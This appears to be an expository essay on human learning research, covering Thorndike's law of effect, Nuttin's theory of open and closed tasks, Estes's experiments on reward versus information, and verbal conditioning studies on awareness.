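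Edward Tolman, Hull's main opponent, held that rewards affect performance but not learning. Some psychologists distrusted this distinction, including McGeoch, who objected that we can find out what someone has learned only by watching what they do. Leeper replied that the same training can lead to very different behaviour under different test conditions, and that it is simpler to suppose that the same learning is used differently in each test than that each test reflects separate learning.

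Hull's version keeps the claim that "right" strengthens a habit, but gives up the claim that it makes an answer more likely whatever the person wants. It may not fit the 1941 result perfectly. Postman reports conflicting evidence on whether animals that have had all they want of a reward still perform a habit they learned for it. If they do, strengthened habits should sometimes have led people to repeat a number in the test of extrasensory perception, even without a motive.

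The increase in 1942 fits both Hull's theory and Tolman's. Once people believe that right answers will stay right, they have a reason to repeat their right numbers but not their wrong ones, so someone who remembered both equally well would repeat only the right ones. To find out whether "right" had left a stronger trace than "wrong", an experimenter would have to ask people to recall their wrong numbers too.

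## Nuttin: answers that will and will not be needed again

Wallach and Henle made a right number useful or useless by changing what they told people about later rounds. The Belgian psychologist Joseph Nuttin built a theory of learning around the same difference. He called a task open if the learner expects to need its answers again, and closed if not. A student who gets a word right in a practice test the day before an examination has an open task. A quiz contestant who scores a point usually has a closed one, because nobody will ask that question again.

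Nuttin proposed that people retain a success because it belongs to a task they still have to do. An unfinished task leaves what he called task tension, a continuing readiness to get on with it, and a right answer becomes part of that task. When the task is closed, the answer has no remaining task to become part of, so being right should not help the learner retain it.

Nuttin's account differs from both older accounts. Thorndike thought that satisfaction strengthens an answer whether or not the learner will need it again. In the plain information account, people remember right and wrong answers equally well, and usefulness matters only later, when they choose what to say. Nuttin thought that usefulness matters as soon as the learner hears "right", because it affects how well the learner remembers the answer. So he could agree with Thorndike that people sometimes remember right answers better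 than wrong ones, but deny that satisfaction was the reason.

### Asking for every earlier answer

The repetition rate is a poor test of this proposal, because learners who want to be correct will hold back answers they remember to be wrong. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking people to recall all their earlier answers, including the wrong ones. People then have as much reason to report wrong answers as right ones, so any difference between the two comes from memory.

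Suppose people guess how many seeds are in each of a series of photographs and hear "right" or "wrong" after every guess. The experimenter tells half of them that the same photographs will come round again, and the other half that all the later photographs will be new. Both groups then see the old photographs and try to recall what they guessed the first time. The accounts predict the following:

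| Task | Law of effect | Plain information account | Nuttin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | People recall right answers better | No difference | People recall right answers better |
| Closed | People recall right answers better | No difference | No difference |

The closed task distinguishes Thorndike's account from both Nuttin's and the plain information account. The open task distinguishes Nuttin's account from the plain information account, but not from Thorndike's.

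### A neglected critique

Nuttin published articles on success and failure in English in 1947 and 1949, and a book in French in 1953. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald thought they had little influence on the American debate, and titled his 1966 article in *Psychological Bulletin* "Nuttin's neglected critique of the law of effect". Postman published a reply in the same journal that year. In *Reward and Punishment in Human Learning*, Nuttin and Greenwald (1968, reissued 2014) asked whether reward strengthens connections, separately for open and closed tasks.

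Estes reports that Postman and Sassenrath reviewed the evidence on the law of effect in 1961 and found the law well supported on the whole. They thought contrary evidence was really relevant only if it showed that rewards fail to work on people who are unaware of the link between response and reward. But they believed even that evidence could not settle the matter, because awareness is so hard to establish.

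That standard leaves out the comparison at the centre of Nuttin's theory. In both open and closed tasks, people hear "right" and know which answer it refers to, so the experimenter does not have to judge what each person was aware of. The two groups differ only in whether they expect to need the answer. The experimenter must still make sure that people believe the instructions, but this is easier to check than whether they dimly noticed a pattern.

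### Red crosses on the slides

Part of the dispute concerned the spread of effect, Thorndike's finding that people repeat wrong answers more often when these are near a right one in the list. Nuttin thought the spread arose from how people remember the outcomes. Someone who recalls hearing "right" at about that point in the list may link it to a neighbouring wrong answer, and then repeat that answer believing it was right.

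Leonard and Raffetto (1968), in *Some evidence supporting Nuttin’s explanation of spread of effect*, tested 66 people individually. Each person saw 40 slides, each with a stimulus and five possible responses, and tried to learn the correct ones. Before the second round, the experimenters told half of the people that a red X would mark every slide they had answered correctly. The other half saw no X. The people who saw the X repeated significantly fewer of their errors, both just before and just after a right answer.

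Nuttin would expect this, since a person who sees no cross on a slide can hardly go on thinking that the earlier answer was right. The result is harder for Thorndike to explain. If "right" had strengthened the neighbouring answers directly, a mark on a different slide would not weaken them, and he would have to say that people were now withholding them.

But people could tell from the missing cross that their earlier answer was wrong, wherever the slide came in the list. They therefore had reason to avoid all their old errors, including those far from any right answer. Buchwald's analysis predicts this too, because people who remember an answer but have forgotten the outcome no longer repeat it by mistake. The crosses would have to reduce errors near a right answer more than distant ones to show that misplaced memories of "right" cause the spread in particular.

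Leonard and Raffetto also told all their subjects to learn the correct responses, so every subject had an open task. Their experiment bears on why people repeat wrong answers, but it cannot show whether "right" strengthens an answer that people don't expect to need again.

### Winning money before an unexpected test

Cohen and Nilsson (1974) came closer to the comparison that Nuttin's theory calls for, with money in place of "right" and "wrong". People studied a list of paired associates, in which the first item of each pair is the cue for the second, and then took two tests. On the first test, some people won or lost money for certain correct responses and others for certain errors, so a person could win money for a wrong answer or lose it for a right one.

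Some people learned about the second test before they took the first, and others only afterwards. On the second test, everyone had to repeat their responses from the first, so a person who remembered a wrong response had no reason to withhold it.

Among people who had not expected a second test, winning money for a response made them more likely to repeat it. Losing money had no significant effect. Among people who had expected the test, neither winning nor losing made any difference.

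Nuttin's proposal suggests the reverse. Reward should have improved memory in people who knew they would need their answers again, but not in those who thought the first test was the last, because their task was closed. Taken alone, the results for people who were surprised by the second test are much as Thorndike's revised law requires. Reward strengthened their responses and punishment did little, though they had no plans to use the answers.

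But an automatic process should also have worked on the people who expected the test. Cohen and Nilsson rejected the law of effect for this reason and turned to the total time hypothesis, which says that how much people learn depends on how long they study. Those who expected a second test probably went over all their answers anyway. Those who did not expect one had little reason to go over any, but winning money could lead them to dwell on the answers that won it.

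Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose that a person who thinks about an answer for *t* seconds later recalls it with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−0.2*t*)

People who expect no further test think about an ordinary answer for one second and about an answer that won money for three. They recall 18 per cent of the ordinary answers and 45 per cent of the winning ones. People who expect a test spend all the time they have, say five seconds, on every answer, and recall 63 per cent of both kinds. Winning makes no difference because they have no more time to spend, even though their recall could still be much better.

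Suppose that money strengthens the connection directly, by as much as two extra seconds of study would. In the group that expects no test, the figures are again 18 and 45 per cent. In the group that expects one, recall rises from 63 to 75 per cent for the answers that won money. Strengthening therefore predicts that money still helps people who expect a test, but by less.

Cohen and Nilsson's finding of no effect is good evidence against strengthening only if their experiment could have detected a difference of roughly this size. The evidence would also be much weaker if the people who expected the test remembered nearly everything, because a reward could not then have helped them remember more. If neither problem applies, the result favours an explanation based on what people chose to study.

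The total time hypothesis does not easily explain the results for losses. Estes expected both rewards and punishments to make people rehearse more. If losing money had held people's attention as well as winning did, they should have remembered the responses that cost them money better too. Perhaps people prefer to think about their winnings. That is plausible, but it means that the pleasantness of an outcome does affect memory, by influencing what people think about.

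### Does an open task only add rehearsal?

Nuttin's "incorporation into a task" may be little more than going over an answer in one's head. In Atkinson and Wickens's theory, new information passes from a very brief sensory register into a short-term store, where it fades with a half-life of about 10 to 15 seconds unless the person rehearses it. People can rehearse only a few items at once, so taking up a new one means dropping another. While an item stays in the store, some of the information about it passes into permanent memory. In this theory, an incentive during study works mainly by making people attend to some items more than others.

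A learner in an open task has a good reason to keep rehearsing a right answer. Capacity for rehearsal is limited, and a wrong answer deserves much less of it because it is useful only as something to avoid. In a closed task, the learner has no reason to rehearse either kind of answer. Rehearsal would therefore produce exactly the results that Nuttin predicts, and task tension would be a name for the learner's motive to rehearse.

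Estes gave three reasons why rehearsal should help people recall a response later, none of which requires the outcome to act on the connection between stimulus and response. Rehearsal gives people more chances to form that connection. It also brings the stimulus to mind outside the setting where they first met it, so the connection is more likely to hold in a new setting. And people rehearsing a stimulus and response often think of them closer together in time than the experimenter presented them.

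An open task therefore adds a second process that favours right answers without ruling out strengthening, so an experimenter who finds better recall of right answers cannot tell which process was responsible. Closing the task removes the most obvious reason for rehearsal, but Cohen and Nilsson's experiment suggests that others may remain. Even in a closed task, people may recall right answers better because they went on thinking about them. Equal recall of right and wrong answers is harder to reconcile with automatic strengthening, provided that participants listened to the outcomes and the experiment was large enough.

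An answer can also hold people's attention because its outcome was unusual, as Postman suggested of the rare "right" in Thorndike's lists. Nuttin and Greenwald examined this kind of isolation in closed tasks, and also the effects of isolated punishments. If a single "wrong" in a long run of "right" makes people remember the answer before it, then the advantage of a rare "right" may have nothing to do with satisfaction.

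A recognition test could also separate rehearsal from strengthening. After an open task, an experimenter could show each item with the learner's earlier answer beside a different one, and ask which one the learner gave. Estes held that recognition depends almost entirely on having encountered the item and the answer together, which fits his finding that discouraging rehearsal hardly affected recognition. The advantage of "right" should therefore largely disappear in such a test if "right" only prompts rehearsal, but some of it should remain if "right" strengthens the connection itself.

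### The pleasure of being right

Nuttin later thought that psychologists had taken the information account too far. Three decades earlier, he recalled, it had been rather shocking to stress the information a reward gives the learner. By then the idea was fashionable, and experimenters often treated "right" and "wrong" as mere cues to which responses people should learn, neglecting that success is also rewarding. Nuttin wanted to study information and reward together, because people learn about the world while looking for things that satisfy their needs. He thought that open tasks described this well, since a person with an open task both knows something and still wants something.

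The complaint is partly justified against Estes. In his theory the prospect of a reward affects which response people choose and how fast they make it, so he had not left motivation out. But he admitted that he still lacked an adequate account of people's motives and how they relate to rewards and punishments. The complaint applies less to Atkinson and Wickens, because they gave reinforcement an attentional role as well as an informational one, and said the attentional role was close to the conventional idea of reward.

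Accepting Nuttin's point does not require accepting the law of effect. People may enjoy hearing "right" and go over the answer for that reason, without the enjoyment directly strengthening any connection. Cohen and Nilsson's subjects could win money for errors and lose it for correct responses, so the money was a poor cue to which responses to learn. Even when they expected no further test, they better remembered the responses that had won them money, but losing money did not improve their memory.

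## Estes: learning about rewards that were never received

Nuttin wanted psychologists to study information and reward together, but Estes's 1967 report describes three attempts to separate them. In the first, Estes gave two groups the same information but let only one find out immediately whether each answer was correct. In the second, he and his colleagues paid two groups the same rewards but showed one group more about what each choice was worth. For the third, he devised a game in which people could learn a card's value but never win it.

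The last two experiments test whether receiving a reward adds anything to knowing about it. They offered points, so students always had a reason to repeat a good choice, unlike in Wallach and Henle's test of extrasensory perception.

### Finding out at once or a minute later

A class of graduate students ran the first experiment at Indiana University in 1957. Two groups of 24 college students learned 12 pairs, each of two letters and two digits, until they got through the whole list without a mistake. Both groups began by seeing every pair once.

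After that, students in what Estes called the Effect condition saw the letters for three seconds and tried to give the digits. Two seconds later the letters came back with the correct digits, so students who had answered correctly knew it almost immediately. In the Information condition, students alternated between going through the whole list giving answers without feedback and going through it just looking at the correct pairs. They usually waited more than a minute, with many other pairs in between, to find out whether an answer was correct.

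If "right" strengthens the answer just before it, the Effect group should have learned faster. It averaged 8.96 trials to learn the list and 45.83 errors, compared with 7.71 trials and 37.79 errors for the Information group. Neither difference was reliable. Estes adds that other experimenters had since found the same lack of benefit several times.

The experiment was small, but precise enough to make a large benefit from immediate confirmation unlikely, provided that the two conditions were otherwise equal. The average numbers of trials had standard errors of 0.48 and 0.64, so the difference of 1.25 trials had a standard error of about 0.8. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a third of a trial fewer with immediate confirmation to nearly three trials more.

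Estes wrote that both groups waited equally long between seeing a pair and having to recall it, to within about two seconds, but this is inconsistent with the timings he gives. In the Information condition, going through the pairs took about 60 seconds and the rest that followed took 30, so students had to remember a pair for about a minute and a half. In the Effect condition, going through the list took at least 96 seconds and the rest took 60, so the wait was about two and a half minutes. The Information group therefore had less time to forget, which could have hidden some benefit of immediate confirmation.

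A defender of Thorndike could also say that students who feel sure of an answer are pleased with it straight away, whatever the experimenter does. But then the experimenter's "right" would account for little of the strengthening, at least for answers that students already know well.

### Seeing what the other button would have paid

In *Paired Associate Learning with Differential Rewards*, Keller, Cole and colleagues (1964), including Estes, kept the rewards the same and varied the information. Their 48 students saw a letter on a screen and pressed one of two buttons. For each letter, each button was always worth a fixed 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points. The 25 letters covered every combination, including five in which both buttons were worth the same. Students tried to find the better button for each letter, and their pay rose with their points, from $1.25 to $2.00 an hour.

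Half of the students saw only the points they had just earned. The rest also saw the points they would have earned by pressing the other button, although they did not receive those points. A given press therefore earned the same reward in both groups, but students who saw both values got twice as much information from it.

If rewards strengthen the responses before them, and larger rewards do so more, students should learn a letter with rewards of 1 and 8 faster than one with rewards of 1 and 2, whether or not they see the second value. On the information account, the size of the reward should hardly matter once students see both values, because they then learn from every press which button is better.

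The table gives the average number of times students pressed the worse button for some of the letters. It includes only letters they learned, meaning they pressed the better button five times in a row.

| Points on the two buttons | Errors when students saw one value | Errors when students saw both values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5.24 | 2.53 |
| 1 and 8 | 3.15 | 2.13 |
| 2 and 4 | 6.76 | 2.18 |
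| 2 and 8 | 3.27 | 2.41 |
| 4 and 6 | 6.71 | 2.11 |
| 6 and 8 | 5.22 | 2.07 |
| All letters with unequal values | 4.85 | 2.34 |

Students who saw one value generally learned faster when the rewards for the two buttons differed more. This pattern disappeared among students who saw both values. Some letters still took longer to learn than others, but the rewards did not explain the order. The easiest letter had rewards of 4 and 8, and the hardest had rewards of 1 and 4.

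Keller and colleagues summarised the speed of learning with a simple model. The student guesses until the letter is learned, and on each trial has the same chance *c* of learning it. The student therefore guesses about 1/*c* times, and half the guesses are wrong, so

average errors = 1 / (2*c*)

This makes *c* 0.21 for students who saw both values and 0.10 for those who saw one. The doubled learning rate is another way of expressing the halved errors in the table, so it isn't additional evidence.

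Suppose a student has a chance *p* of learning any one value on the screen. A student who sees two values then has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)² of learning at least one. If this equals 0.214, *p* must be about 0.113. Keller and colleagues compared this with the learning rate for letters that paid 1 and 8, among students who saw only one value at a time. Learning either value of these letters was enough to choose correctly, because 1 was the lowest possible payment and 8 the highest. The rate was 0.112, almost exactly as predicted. The calculation assumes that one value is also enough when students see both, which is doubtful for a letter that pays 4 and 6.

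### Why reward size seemed to matter

Students who saw one value at a time often knew the value of only one button. If it was worth 8 points, they could safely stay with it, and if it was worth 1, they had nothing to lose by trying the other. A value in between left them unsure. Keller and colleagues estimated that students who knew only one button's value tried the other button 90 per cent of the time when the known value was 2 points, 80 per cent when it was 4 and 20 per cent when it was 6. The actual chances that the other button gave more points were 60, 40 and 20 per cent.

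On this explanation, a letter whose buttons give 6 and 8 is hard because someone who finds the 6 rarely looks for anything better. In 8 of the 48 cases with such a letter, the student pressed the worse button on all of the last ten trials. These students probably never found out about the 8, though anyone watching would think the steady reward had stamped in a habit. Among students who could see both values, nobody got stuck on the worse button.

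When students saw both values, they learned the letter with rewards of 1 and 8 points no faster than the letter with rewards of 6 and 8. This counts against a reply that a defender of strengthening might make, that seeing both values changes how the rewards feel, so 6 points are less satisfying if you can see that you missed 8. If that were so, getting 1 point instead of 8 should be the most annoying outcome, and students should quickly stop making that mistake.

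When a letter's two buttons had equal values, students had no reason to prefer either, but they still tended to settle on one. If points strengthen the press that earns them, students should have settled sooner when both buttons were worth 8 points than when both were worth 1. Students who saw both values did not settle sooner. Before settling on one button, they pressed the other an average of 2.95 times when both were worth 8 and 2.32 times when both were worth 1.

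The plain information account does not explain why students settled on one button at all. Keller and colleagues suggested that pressing the same button each time was just a simple strategy, and students did follow it less strictly than they followed a real preference. After five identical presses in a row, they pressed the same button again 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when one button paid more.

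Keller and colleagues also looked for gradual strengthening while students were still guessing. If each rewarded press makes the same press more likely, runs of correct presses should get longer. For students who saw one value, the first four runs did not get steadily longer, averaging 1.79, 1.83, 1.79 and 1.77 presses. This evidence against strengthening is weaker than it looks, because the averages leave out the long run of correct presses that showed a student had learned the letter, and strengthening could have produced that run.

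### How an expected reward guides choice

Estes used these results to develop the information account, in which people link things in memory simply because they experienced them together. He proposed that each link forms completely or not at all. When a card comes up again and reminds a person of its value, expecting a high reward makes them more likely to choose it, and expecting a low one makes them less likely to. If they remember the values of several cards, they compare them and usually choose the card with the highest value.

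A reward can therefore affect later choices only if the person has learned what it went with. Estes thought this also applied when an experimenter's approval changed how often people used certain words.

The theory can explain why people are quicker to choose something that pays well. Keller and colleagues timed the presses of students who saw one value. The students pressed faster when the better button paid more, even late in the experiment. They took 1.22 seconds on average when both buttons paid 8 and 1.33 seconds when both paid 1. They were also slightly faster with a letter that paid 6 and 8 than with one that paid 1 and 8, which we would not expect if they were weighing up a hard decision.

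Students even tended to respond faster to letters with large rewards when they had not yet learned the correct button. Keller and colleagues concluded that learning that a letter has a large reward is separate from learning which button to press. Estes's theory allows for this because the letter can remind a student of a large reward before the student knows how to get it. A reward can therefore make people respond more readily without giving them information about which response is correct.

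The theory allows rewards to help learning indirectly in two ways, by making people rehearse and by changing what they look at. Estes describes an experiment by Witryol, Lowden and Fagan in which children received high rewards whenever they chose between stimuli that differed in one respect, such as colour, and low rewards when the stimuli differed in another. The reward did not depend on which stimulus they picked. The children later solved a new problem faster when the solution depended on the feature that had come with high rewards, apparently because they paid more attention to it. Estes could accept this result because he claimed only that the size of a reward does not affect how easily a link forms between two things once a person has noticed both.

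### The cards that never paid

In all the experiments so far, people learned what a choice was worth by receiving a reward for it. Estes wanted to see what would happen if people learned the value without ever getting the reward. In 1961 he tested 40 Indiana undergraduates, who each received $2 for taking part and tried to collect as many points as they could.

The students saw pairs of cards with a nonsense syllable on each card. One card in every pair was worth nothing. To earn points, a student had to choose the other card and guess its exact value. The experimenter then announced a value, and if both the choice and the guess were correct, a counter buzzed to show that the student had won that many points.

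Four of the valuable cards had fixed values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Two others varied at random, one worth either 1 or 2 points and the other either 3 or 4. Once students knew the two possible values of a random card, they guessed correctly about half the time. The remaining two were "never-right" cards, which seemed to vary in the same way, but the experimenter made sure the student's guess was always wrong.

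Suppose a student chooses the never-right card worth 3 or 4 and guesses 1. The experimenter announces 3 or 4, and the student wins nothing. Next time the student guesses 3, and the experimenter announces 4. The student then guesses 4, and the experimenter announces 3. The student learns that the card is worth 3 or 4 but never hears the counter buzz for it. This looks like bad luck to anyone who has not noticed the pattern. Estes mixed all the cards together and expected that students would not notice, although he does not report asking them whether they did.

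Training continued until a student went through all the pairs without an error. For the random and never-right cards, either possible value counted as a correct guess. Students made an average of 5.62 errors on the low random card and 6.70 on the high one, compared with 6.92 on the low never-right card and 5.88 on the high one. Winning points made little difference to how quickly they learned.

Estes then paired each of the eight valuable cards with every other. He no longer told students the values, and the counter buzzed after every choice. Each student saw each pair twice, which gave 80 choices per comparison. The table shows how often students preferred a random or never-right card to each card with a fixed value.

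| Card | Chosen over fixed 1 | Chosen over fixed 2 | Chosen over fixed 3 | Chosen over fixed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 or 2 | 85% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Never-right, 1 or 2 | 76% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, 3 or 4 | 100% | 95% | 79% | 5% |
| Never-right, 3 or 4 | 95% | 92% | 74% | 1% |

Students chose the never-right card worth 3 or 4 over the fixed card worth 2 in 92 per cent of choices. The fixed card had earned them two points whenever they chose it and correctly guessed its value, while the never-right card had earned them nothing. If points strengthened choices only when students received them, the students should have preferred the fixed card.

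The most sensitive test compares a random card with the never-right card of the same values. Students knew the same things about both, so a history of winning could influence their choice. They chose the random card 61 per cent of the time when both were worth 1 or 2, but only 44 per cent when both were worth 3 or 4. The average preference for cards that had brought rewards was just 0.52, where 0.50 means no preference.

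The average of 0.52 comes from 160 choices, so chance could move it by about eight percentage points either way, and by more if students tended to make the same choice twice. A small strengthening effect could easily go undetected. The low random card had a modest advantage over its never-right counterpart, which Estes thought was probably real. But if rewards strengthen choices, and larger rewards do so at least as much, the high random card should have had an advantage too, and students slightly preferred its never-right counterpart.

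### Was seeing the value a reward in itself?

The name "never-right" is a little misleading. Students always guessed the value of these cards wrongly, but whenever they chose one in training, it was the right card. They could tell this from the announced value of 3 or 4, because the other card was worth nothing. A defender of Thorndike could therefore say that the number itself was satisfying and strengthened the choice. If a 4 was also more satisfying than a 1, strengthening would produce preferences much like those Estes found.

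This objection is reasonable, but it requires people to be pleased by points they have just failed to win. A student who missed four points might well be more annoyed than one who missed one. And if the number alone strengthened choices about as much as the number and the points together, winning the points added almost nothing. The defender would have to say that learning about a reward is as satisfying as getting it, which leaves little difference between strengthening and information in this experiment.

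The button experiment also counts against the objection. Students who saw both values saw the same two numbers whichever button they pressed, so if a large number strengthened the press just before it, the 8 would have strengthened wrong presses as well as right ones. These students still learned about twice as fast as the others. To do so, they had to connect each number with its button, including the button they had not pressed.

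An experimenter could go further and let people learn values without making any choice. Nunnally, Duchnowski and Parker did something like this with second-grade children, using a wheel bordered with nonsense syllables. As Estes describes it, a child gained two cents when the wheel stopped at one syllable, lost one cent at another, and neither gained nor lost at a third. The children later looked for a 25-cent prize in boxes labelled with the syllables, and they tended to pick boxes with the syllable that had brought them money. That money had depended on where the wheel stopped, not on the child choosing the syllable. But the children did receive the money, and they also looked longer at the syllable that had come with it. The experiment shows that rewards can guide a new choice without having strengthened that choice earlier, but it does not show that they can do so when people never receive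 them.

Estes wrote that people choose the option with the highest anticipated reward, but the students in his card experiment did not choose the cards that would win them the most points. When the random card was worth 3 or 4, their best strategy was to guess 4 every time, which would be right about half the time and earn an average of two points a choice. The fixed card worth 3 would have given them three points every time, but they chose the random card 79 per cent of the time.

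They may have been following instructions. The experimenter had asked them to choose the card they thought had the larger value, and the random card was sometimes worth 4. If so, they used the numbers as facts about the cards, which fits the information account very well. It is less clear that they chose the cards because they looked forward to winning, as Estes's theory suggests.

Estes wrote that "a strengthening effect cannot be ruled out" but found it striking that his data gave no positive support for one. This is a fair judgement, because the card experiment provides good evidence that people can learn and use a reward's value without receiving the reward, but weaker evidence that receiving it has no further effect.

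### When the reward comes late

Under the law of effect, people should learn more slowly when a reward comes late. On Estes's theory, a delay slows learning only if people have forgotten what they saw or did by the time the reward arrives. Buchwald's students had even done better when "right" and "wrong" came a round late.

Estes found support for this in experiments that changed the demands on memory but not the delay. Saltzman used the same stimuli, responses and intervals in two conditions. Delay had no effect when people could easily keep the material in mind, but it harmed learning when they had more to remember. Hockman asked children to turn off a coloured light by pressing the correct button. With an orange light and a green one, delaying the outcome by up to 30 seconds made essentially no difference. When he added a red light that needed the same button as the orange one, delays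 of 10 and 30 seconds slowed learning somewhat. The children still had only two buttons, but they now had to remember which of three colours they had seen.

Kintsch and McCoy gave adults a good chance to keep the stimulus in mind. They showed a nonsense syllable, waited for the person to press a left or right key, and lit a lamp above the correct key zero, four or eight seconds later. People made slightly fewer errors with longer delays.

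Atkinson and Wickens describe an experiment by Atkinson in which delaying the correct answer could hurt learning, help it or have no effect. People learned to pair three-letter groups with digits, and the correct digit appeared immediately or after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. For some pairs, people had to count backwards during the delay, which stopped them from rehearsing. When the digit then appeared alone, they did worse the longer they had waited, because they had often forgotten which letters it belonged to. When the letters appeared again with the digit, the delay had no effect. On pairs without counting, the same people did better after a longer delay. They could use the time to find a way of remembering the letters, or to go over an answer they already knew.

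Someone who believes that rewards strengthen responses could argue that a reward acts on whatever response the learner still has in mind, so it can work after a delay as long as the learner remembers the response. This would explain why delay is sometimes harmless, but not why it sometimes helps.

### When a larger reward helps

In the button experiment, students who saw one value learned some letters much faster than others, even though every press earned points. This does not fit Thorndike's idea that all rewards above a threshold work equally well. Estes proposed that people generally respond faster for larger rewards, but choose more accurately only when the size of the reward helps them identify the correct response.

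Estes cited an experiment in which Farley and Hokanson paid people between nothing and one cent. Using instructions, they separately varied how much a payment revealed about whether a response was correct. People learned faster and reached a higher level when the payments were more informative, but the amount paid made no difference.

Money can still affect what people choose to study. Atkinson and Wickens report that Harley promised one group a payment for each pair they later recalled and promised another group nothing. The groups learned at virtually the same rate. But when Harley promised each person payment for some pairs and not for others, people learned the paid pairs better. A later experiment suggested that this was mainly because people neglected the unpaid pairs. If money strengthened each link directly, paying for every pair should have helped too. It probably made no difference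 because people already wanted to do well and had no unpaid pairs to take attention from.

Whether people favour the valuable pairs also depends on how they study. Kirk Gibson promised people 11, 22 or 99 points for remembering pairs, each made up of a three-letter group and a single letter. They had to keep track of nine pairs at a time. When the same nine groups were reused with new letters, people rehearsed several pairs at once and remembered the 99-point pairs markedly better. When every pair used a new group, people found it easier to work out a way of remembering each pair as it appeared, and the number of points made no difference. The points affected memory only when people could easily study some pairs more at the expense of others.

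In these experiments, people knew before they answered what a correct answer would be worth, so the promise of a reward could change how they studied. Geoffrey Loftus, also at Stanford, tested whether the promise could help people later, when they searched their memories. In a pilot study that Atkinson and Wickens describe, he told people the value of some pairs only at the test. They took longer to give a wrong answer when 99 points were at stake, but they did not get more answers right.

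## Verbal conditioning: does approval work on people who do not notice it?

The students in Estes's experiments knew that the points were feedback on the choice they had just made, so the results cannot show how a reward affects people who have not connected it with anything. In the 1950s psychologists began to study this by asking people to talk, murmuring approval after words of a certain kind, and counting how often people used such words afterwards.

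If approval changes people's speech even when they don't notice which words it follows, the result is hard to reconcile with the information account. Nobody has given them a problem to solve, so they have no correct answers to repeat, and they can't use a pattern they never noticed. If only people who notice the pattern change their speech, either account can explain the result, but there is no longer what would have been the best evidence for the strengthening account.

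### "Mmm-hmm" after plural nouns

*The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (Greenspoon, 1955) began this line of research. *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) describes the procedure. People said any words they liked, and the experimenter said "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They said significantly more plural nouns than a control group who did not hear the sound. Greenspoon interviewed everyone briefly and excluded from the analysis anyone who had connected "mmm-hmm" with plural nouns.

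The procedure came from B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning, in which an animal acts freely and the experimenter rewards one class of actions. Greenspoon treated plural nouns as such a class, much like a rat's lever presses. Leaving out the people who saw the connection fit this view, because Skinner held that "a reinforcing connection need not be obvious to the individual reinforced". According to Estes, the many studies that followed at first seemed to show consistently that approval worked whether or not people were aware of the pattern.

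*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, an early replication at Harvard, gives an idea of the size of the change. Psychology students tested 17 fellow students, mostly in their own rooms, and told them it was a study of vocabulary. They asked each person to say 800 words. The experimenter listened to the first 100 without comment, then approved either plural nouns or adverbs in the next 300. Some experimenters said "mmm-hmm" or "good", and others just made a show of writing the word down.

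Thirteen of 14 people used plural nouns more often. The median increase was 95 per cent, and individual increases ranged from 6 to 2,800 per cent. The largest percentages are less impressive than they look, because going from one plural noun in ten minutes to five is an increase of 400 per cent. Nine of 16 people said no adverbs in their first 100 words, so the experimenter had none to approve.

In a second experiment, the students approved words about travel for some people and words about living things for others. The approved kind increased in 14 of 16 cases, by a median of 175 per cent, and the other kind did not change significantly. So people were not just drifting towards both topics as they ran out of other words.

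When asked what they had noticed, 12 of the 14 people in the first experiment mentioned the approval or the writing. Six correctly named the kind of word that prompted it, two named something close, and four could not say. In the second experiment most people again noticed the approval, but ten of those 13 could not correctly identify the category. Five of the ten had part of it, such as "geographic locations" when the experimenter was approving travel words. In the replication, people who became aware did not behave strikingly differently from those who did not, although with so few people only a very large difference would have stood out.

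Some of the remarks fit the information account well. One person explained, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them". This person was trying to please the experimenter, which gave them a reason to use the approval even though nobody had asked them to learn anything.

### A wrong idea that works

Don Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment but questioned the subjects more closely. None of them could say that "mmm-hmm" followed plural nouns, but this supports Greenspoon less than it seems to. Thirty-four subjects thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and 11 of those had also concluded that "mmm-hmm" meant they should stay in the same category.

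A wrong idea about what earns approval can still increase the approved response. Suppose a person says "apples", hears "mmm-hmm", and takes this as a sign to stay with fruit. They will probably go on to "pears" and "plums", since people tend to list such things in the plural, and so they say more plural nouns without ever thinking about plurals. Dulany's results fit this account. Subjects who linked the approval with staying in a category showed a highly significant increase in plural nouns, and those who only thought that the study was about associations showed a moderate one. Subjects who offered no hypothesis did not differ from the controls.

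Greenspoon asked whether people knew his rule, but a person can follow a different idea that overlaps with it. Hineline (2013), in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, calls such an idea a "correlated hypothesis". With his interview, Greenspoon would have counted Dulany's 11 subjects as unaware.

Taffel's version of the task, also from 1955, makes the pattern easier to spot. On each trial the person sees a card with a verb and six pronouns ("I", "we", "you", "he", "she" and "they"), and makes up a sentence that starts with one of the pronouns and uses the verb. The experimenter says "good" after sentences that start with, for example, "I" or "we". The person has only six ways to start a sentence, and can wonder between cards what "good" meant. Dixon reports that experimenters who used this task found a close correlation between learning and awareness. In two studies from 1964,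 by Lanyon and by Goodstein and colleagues, people who did not know the rule did not change at all.

Charles Spielberger thought earlier experimenters had failed to notice that some people were aware because they asked them too little. His student Levin gave people a short interview and then a longer, more sensitive one. Some people who had seemed unaware in the short interview showed in the longer one that they knew what brought approval, and these people had changed their behaviour. When he used a long interview, Spielberger found no evidence that approval affected people who were truly unaware.

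A little arithmetic shows how far a short interview can mislead. Suppose that 30 people in 100 notice the pattern and raise their use of "I" and "we" by 20 percentage points, and that the other 70 do not change at all. If the interviewer identifies only half of those who noticed, 85 people remain in the "unaware" group, 15 of whom in fact noticed. The average increase in that group is

(15 × 20 + 70 × 0) / 85 = 3.5 percentage points

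If an interview fails to identify some participants who noticed the pattern, a large enough experiment would appear to show conditioning without awareness even if everyone who changed was aware. Crowne and colleagues still found significant conditioning after they discarded everyone who reported the correct pattern, but their interview had only five questions and could have missed some aware participants.

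### Did people notice before they changed?

A long interview can mislead in the opposite direction, by creating the awareness it is meant to detect. Suppose that, in 30 of 100 people, "good" automatically raises the use of "I" and "we" by 20 points, and none of the 30 notices anything at the time. An interviewer then asks everyone whether they made some kinds of sentence more than others, and whether "good" seemed to follow any particular kind. The 30 made many such sentences and heard "good" after each, so they work out the rule during the interview. The other 70 have fewer examples to recall and report nothing. The experimenter finds an increase only among the "aware" people and wrongly concludes that awareness produced it, although they became aware only after the increase.

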